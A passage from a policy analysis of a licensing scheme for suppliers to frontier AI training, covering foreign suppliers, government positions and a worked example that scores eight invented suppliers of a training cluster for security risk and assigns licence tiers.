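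The European case is probably the closest parallel. Websites found it safer to deal with a few large suppliers, even though nobody had banned the small ones. AI developers might do the same if a supplier's tier became a mark of quality, and a small cloud firm with only a registration could lose customers whose work required nothing more. The regulator could reduce this risk by stating on its public register what each tier means.

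The scheme could also reduce the work for small suppliers. A limited-licence applicant that already holds a recognised security certificate should not have to pay for another audit of the same controls. Several small data centres could share one approved security team, and a start-up could get a temporary licence with a low capacity limit while it built up a record. Some start-ups would still be unable to meet the security standard for holding frontier weights.

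### Suppliers in other countries

An American regulator could reach fabs in Taiwan and South Korea only through importers, customers or the host governments. It could, for example, let only licensed importers bring AI chips into the country and require them to collect production reports from the fabs. The EU similarly reaches critical foreign suppliers through the banks that use them. Once a supplier is designated as critical, banks may use it only if it sets up an EU subsidiary within 12 months. This gives regulators a local company to inspect and fine.

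Mutual recognition would be cheaper. A US regulator would accept a Dutch investigation of ASML, for example, and the Dutch would accept an American investigation of Nvidia. The countries would need similar standards, a way to share confidential findings and a right to withdraw recognition quickly. Such arrangements can be fragile. Europe had largely relied on American certification of the Boeing 737 MAX, but after two crashes it grounded the aircraft a day before the United States did and then carried out its own review.

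None of these governments seems to have a supplier licence for AI yet, so there are no licences to recognise. They do control some exports. Taiwan, for example, added Huawei and SMIC to its own export-control list in June 2025. But Feith told the Senate that Dutch and Japanese firms still sell China much of the equipment, parts and servicing it needs. The governments could therefore agree on how to investigate a supplier and still disagree about whom it may supply.

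South Korea has particular reason to want predictable rules. BIS decided to end the standing permission for Samsung and SK Hynix to bring American equipment into their Chinese factories, then allowed it for 2026 only. A fab takes years to build and pay for, so a one-year permission leaves its owner with little certainty.

China can retaliate against interference with suppliers that it owns or depends on. In September 2025 the Dutch government took control of important decisions at Nexperia, a Chinese-owned chipmaker. China then blocked exports from Nexperia's Chinese plant, which packaged most of the company's chips, and carmakers on several continents ran short. The Dutch government suspended its order in November. Feith says threats from Beijing also led the US administration to shelve the BIS rule on part-owned subsidiaries of blacklisted firms. A licensing regulator that refused a Chinese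 supplier should expect pressure to reverse the decision, particularly if data centres needed the supplier's transformers.

Business might also move to countries that don't require a licence. Fees of 0.06% would hardly justify moving a data centre, but months of uncertainty might, especially before construction begins. Nvidia and AMD argued that the Diffusion Rule could push countries towards Chinese technology. Feith, who favours strict controls, cites an estimate that Huawei will make about 1% to 2% as much advanced AI computing capacity as the United States in 2026. If that is roughly right, few large buyers could switch to Huawei soon. Buyers could more easily rent Nvidia chips in a country with weaker rules.

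Requiring American developers to use licensed suppliers abroad as well as at home would remove much of their incentive to move abroad. Foreign developers could still go elsewhere. The remote-access rule deals with a similar problem by threatening countries that tolerate evasion. Commerce may respond with import restrictions or blacklisting, The Vanguard USA reported. An allied government might accept such threats as a way to keep chips from China but resent them as a way to impose an American licence on its own companies.

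### Where governments stand

No government seems to have endorsed a general licence for domestic suppliers of frontier AI by early December 2026. In Washington, supporters of export controls do not necessarily support domestic licensing. Feith argues that strict controls on China are compatible with light regulation at home, and the Commerce Department said it dropped the Diffusion Rule partly because the rule would have burdened companies.

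The European Commission already accepts close supervision of technology suppliers to banks, but it objected strongly to the Diffusion Rule's ranking of countries. According to ABC News, a spokesman said EU members should be able to buy American AI chips without limits. The British government declined to back ControlAI's bill. Malaysia's planned disclosure duty for data centres would not require a licence.

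According to Moroses (2026), in *Commerce Curbs Chips Access After Nvidia CEO Resigns*, China's government objected that the remote-access rule, an American restriction on Chinese companies, was contrary to what the two countries' leaders had agreed. That objection gives little indication of how Beijing would treat a licence for suppliers inside China.

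## A worked example: one training cluster and its suppliers

This example shows how the parts of the illustrative scheme would work together. An American developer rents 100,000 chips for one 90-day frontier training run. It depends on eight suppliers: a chip designer, a fab, a packager, a server maker, a cloud operator, the building's landlord, a power supplier, and a contractor whose six employees administer the cluster's storage. All nine firms are invented because no government runs a scheme like this one, but most of the figures for power, cost and staff come from real sites.

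### The cluster

The invented cluster copies the first two buildings at Abilene, Texas, where Oracle owns the chips and OpenAI uses them. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Abilene* puts about 50,000 of Nvidia's GB200 chips in the first building. It estimates that the two buildings together hold 255,000 H100-equivalents, have 206 megawatts of power for computing equipment and cost $7.8 billion. That computing capacity is about 4 billion TPP, sixteen times the threshold for a full licence. At 40% utilisation, the 90-day run would take about 8 × 10^26 operations, more than were used to train Grok 4.

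Few people work at such a site. Advisor Perspectives (2025) reported that the local development agency expected about 100 skilled jobs from the first phase at Abilene, with only 57 guaranteed. Larger sites may not need many more. Crusoe and Lancium (2026) promise just over 100 long-term jobs at a planned campus in Childress, Texas, with about five times the power. The invented site has 100 staff.

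The contract values are rough five-year totals. Two come from real contracts for a site of similar size. IREN, a data-centre company, agreed to supply Microsoft with 200 megawatts of Nvidia computing capacity for about $9.7 billion over five years, and to buy the chips and related equipment from Dell for about $5.8 billion. Subtracting Dell's price from the cost of the Abilene buildings leaves about $2 billion for everything else. Epoch AI's model spreads the cost of a facility at about 13% a year, which would mean rent of $1.3 billion over five years. Its assumptions about electricity prices and use imply a power bill of about $122 million a year.

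The chips cost far less to make than to buy. Epoch AI's *NVIDIA’s B200 costs around $6,400 to produce, with memory accounting for half* estimates $900 a chip for the logic dies and $1,100 for packaging, against a reported selling price of $30,000 to $40,000. For 100,000 chips, the fab would receive about $90 million, the packager $110 million and the designer $3 billion to $4 billion. The analyst Rasgon, in *How much does a GW of data center capacity actually cost*, estimates that the foundry receives about $1.1 billion per gigawatt, or $230 million for this cluster, which is close to the $200 million total for the fab and packager. The contractor's fee of $1 million a year is a guess.

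### Scoring the eight suppliers

Each supplier gets a score from 0 to 3 on each of the four risk questions, with 3 the most worrying. On the first two questions, 1 means the supplier could act only by tampering with a product before delivery, 2 means it has indirect or partial power during the run, and 3 means it has direct power. For the time needed to replace the supplier, 0 means under a month, 1 means under a year, 2 means one to three years, and 3 means longer. The last score depends on how hard it would be to notice the supplier's worst plausible failure.

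| Supplier | See or copy | Alter or stop | Time to replace | Would anyone notice? | Main reasons |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cloud operator | 3 | 3 | 1 | 3 | Administers the machines and keeps the logs |
| Contractor | 3 | 3 | 0 | 3 | Can copy or delete checkpoints; the operator's staff could take over its work |
| Chip designer | 2 | 2 | 2 | 3 | Its software runs on every chip; a rival's chips would need new code |
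| Landlord | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | Controls the doors and cooling |
| Fab | 0 | 1 | 3 | 3 | Could tamper in theory; has no equal |
| Packager | 0 | 1 | 3 | 2 | As for the fab, but tests might reveal a change |
| Server maker | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | Could install a backdoor; has several rivals |
| Power supplier | 0 | 2 | 2 | 0 | Can stop the run, but everyone would know |

The landlord's replacement score is based on how long it takes to build elsewhere. Crusoe (2026), the company that developed the Abilene site, says it built the first two buildings and connected their power in under a year. By Epoch AI's dates, though, the first building took about 16 months from land clearing to full operation, and the second took almost 19.

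The power supplier's score depends on whether the site has backup power. OpenAI's part of Abilene draws mainly on the grid and has a 350-megawatt gas plant in reserve, according to WTOP News' *Microsoft takes over a Texas AI data center expansion* (2026). The hypothetical supplier operates the site's only power plant, so it can stop the whole training run.

Two recent cases support the contractor's high scores. *A group of users leaked Anthropic’s AI model Mythos* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026), citing Bloomberg, reports that in April 2026 a private online group gained access to Mythos, an Anthropic model that only selected organisations could use, partly because one member worked for an Anthropic contractor. The group could use the model, which is much less serious than having its weights. According to The Next Web, Anthropic said it had no evidence that the access went beyond the contractor's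 systems.

The other case did not involve AI but is closer to the invented contractor's position. The Justice Department's *Federal Jury Convicts Virgina Man* describes twin brothers who worked for a company that hosted data for US government agencies. In February 2025 the company discovered that one of them had a felony conviction and fired both in an online meeting. Over the next several hours they deleted about 96 government databases. Both had pleaded guilty to computer crimes in 2015, so an ordinary criminal-record check should have revealed the problem before they had any access.

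### Three rankings

Closeness is the sum of the first two scores. An equals sign marks a tie.

| Supplier | By closeness (score) | By contract value (five years) | By all four answers (total) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cloud operator | 1= (6) | 1 ($9.7 billion) | 1 (10) |
| Contractor | 1= (6) | 8 ($5 million) | 2= (9) |
| Chip designer | 3= (4) | 3 ($3–4 billion) | 2= (9) |
| Landlord | 3= (4) | 4 ($1.3 billion) | 4 (8) |
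| Fab | 7= (1) | 7 ($90 million) | 5 (7) |
| Packager | 7= (1) | 6 ($110 million) | 6 (6) |
| Server maker | 5= (2) | 2 ($5.8 billion) | 7 (5) |
| Power supplier | 5= (2) | 5 ($610 million) | 8 (4) |

The contractor ranks joint first by closeness but last by contract value. The regulator could cover it with a low spending threshold, such as the $250,000 a year Massachusetts uses for casino vendors, but that would also cover many builders and caterers.

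The fab ranks near the bottom by both closeness and contract value, although a developer that lost it would have no other supplier. The logic dies it makes are cheap relative to their importance, accounting for about 1% of what the cloud operator charges. The fab scores 3 both for replacement and for how hard a failure would be to notice, but this raises it only to fifth when all four answers are counted.

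The contractor and the chip designer both total 9 across the four answers, but the operator could remove the contractor in a day, while replacing the designer's chips would take at least a year. The scheme therefore doesn't use the totals to assign tiers.

### Tiers, evidence and duties

| Supplier | Tier | Evidence it files | Main duties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cloud operator | Full licence | Owners above 5%, audited accounts, staff checks, live demonstration of controls, links with developers | Report usage monthly; suspend a customer on a written order |
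| Contractor | Limited licence | Owners above 10%, accounts, checks on all six staff, proof that it meets the security standard for frontier weights | Report staff changes; let the operator record every session |
| Chip designer | Limited licence | Owners above 10%, accounts, firmware security, stakes in developers | Enter chips in the registry; warn customers of flaws |
| Server maker | Limited licence | Owners above 10%, accounts, security certificate | Record which chips are in which server; check buyers |
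| Landlord | Limited licence | Owners above 10%, insolvency plan, test of backup cooling | Log visitors; warn before work that could interrupt a run |
| Fab | Registration | Owners above 25%, signed declaration | Report output; give early warning of shortages |
| Packager | Registration | Same as the fab | Report dies received and chips shipped |
| Power supplier | Registration | Same as the fab | Supply meter readings; warn of planned outages |

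No tier in the illustrative scheme quite fits the contractor. The contractor administers machines at a site of 4 billion TPP, so the scheme, read literally, would class it as an operator and require a full licence, which is excessive for six people who look after storage. The limited tier fits better, because it already covers small operators that hold a frontier model's weights. But the contractor can access the weights without holding them, so the limited tier should cover access as well.

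The regulator would have eight supplier files: one full licence, four limited licences and three registrations. If the earlier guesses of staff hours per tier are right, the files would take about 4,200 hours, or just over two and a half years of one person's work. The cloud operator would account for 71% of that.

The cluster would also require about 200 checks on individuals. We assume that all 100 site staff can reach the machines unescorted, that another 40 people administer them remotely, and that each of the five licensed firms has ten directors and large owners. The contractor's six employees would also be checked. The registry would need an entry for each chip, but the server maker could group the chips by rack, leaving about 1,400 transfers to confirm instead of 100,000.

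A real case would probably involve more firms. SiliconANGLE (2025) reported that Crusoe and the investment firm Blue Owl Capital owned the Abilene data centre and that Oracle had leased it for 15 years. Lancium, an energy company, owns the land, so the regulator could need three files for the landlord alone. But a second cluster that used the same chips and servers would need only four new files, because the regulator would already have files on the designer, server maker, fab and packager.

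### Changing one fact at a time

#### The developer owns the data centre

Meta both owns and uses its Prometheus site, according to Epoch AI. If the invented developer did the same, it would need the full licence itself, and the cloud operator and landlord would no longer be on the list. The number of files would fall from eight to seven, and the other suppliers would keep their tiers.

The contractor would now be the only outsider that could copy the developer's model through its work running the machines. But the regulator would also lose an outside source of usage figures, so it should have an independent firm run the meters and logs. That would offset part of the saving from having one fewer file.

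#### The run is split over four sites

Suppose the developer rents 25,000 chips at each of four sites, and each site has a different operator, landlord and power supplier. OpenAI already has several sites, and Epoch AI expects SoftBank to own the hardware at two of them and Oracle at the rest. This does not mean that OpenAI splits single training runs across sites.

Each hypothetical site would have about 1 billion TPP, still four times the full-licence threshold. The regulator would have 17 files, including four full licences, and its work would more than triple to about 14,100 hours. Under Senate bill S.5616, each site would have exceeded the reporting threshold if eight-bit operations counted, but not if only 16-bit operations did.

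Splitting the run across four sites would make theft easier, because each site would probably hold a complete copy of the weights that its operator could copy. Stoppages would be less damaging, because an outage at one site would take away only a quarter of the chips. The landlords and power suppliers would therefore score lower on their ability to stop the run. The contractor would become more dangerous if it administered storage at all four sites, because it could damage every copy of the checkpoints.

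#### A foreign buyer acquires the cloud operator's parent

None of the scores changes on the day of the sale, because the same staff still run the same machines. The operator also keeps its tier, which is already the highest. But the regulator needs new evidence on the buyer, its owners and its lenders. A Norwegian pension fund might satisfy the regulator quickly, while a company controlled by a restricted government probably never would.

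A new investigation could take up to 180 days, twice as long as the training run. If it began only after the sale, the buyer might have the finished weights before the regulator reached a decision. The licence should therefore require approval before the sale closes. The Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States, a group of federal agencies, could also review the sale on national-security grounds.

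If the developer wants to leave, its contract could make that expensive. Under the IREN deal, Microsoft pays 20% in advance for each batch of chips and gets credit for that payment only after the 24th month, according to TechInformed.

#### The contractor fails an inspection

On day 45 of the run, inspectors find that two people who left the contractor months ago still have working passwords. The regulator should cut off the contractor and leave the cluster running. At the IREN contract's price, each day the cluster was stopped would cost about $5.3 million, slightly more than the contractor would earn in five years.

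The operator should close the contractor's accounts before anyone tells the contractor why, because of what the twin brothers did in the hours after they lost their jobs. A suspension would normally wait for the tribunal, but the regulator should treat this case as an immediate danger, because otherwise people who knew they were about to lose access could keep it for up to two weeks.

The operator would then search 45 days of logs for signs of copying. Logs that the contractor could edit would be weak evidence, so the operator should always keep a separate copy. The regulator would also reopen the operator's own file, because the operator should have noticed the old passwords.

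### How much depends on the scores

The contractor and the cloud operator would stay ahead on closeness even if any one score changed by a point. The ranking by total score across all four answers is much less stable. If replacement counted double, the fab would overtake the contractor by 10 points to 9. If the fab's scores reflected only a chip shortage and not tampering, its total would fall from 7 to about 4, tying it with the power supplier for last place. Counting tampering and leaving it out are both defensible, because there is no confirmed public case of it.

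The tiers depend mostly on what each firm does and how much computing capacity is involved, so changing the scores would not affect any tier except the contractor's. If the operator encrypted the checkpoints and kept the keys, the contractor could still delete files but could no longer read the weights, and registration might be enough.

The advice to keep the cluster running after a failed inspection depends on the contractor's replacement score of 0. If the contractor had written the storage software and nobody else could run it, cutting off the contractor's access might stop the run anyway. The regulator would then do better to let the contractor keep working under a monitor who approved every change.
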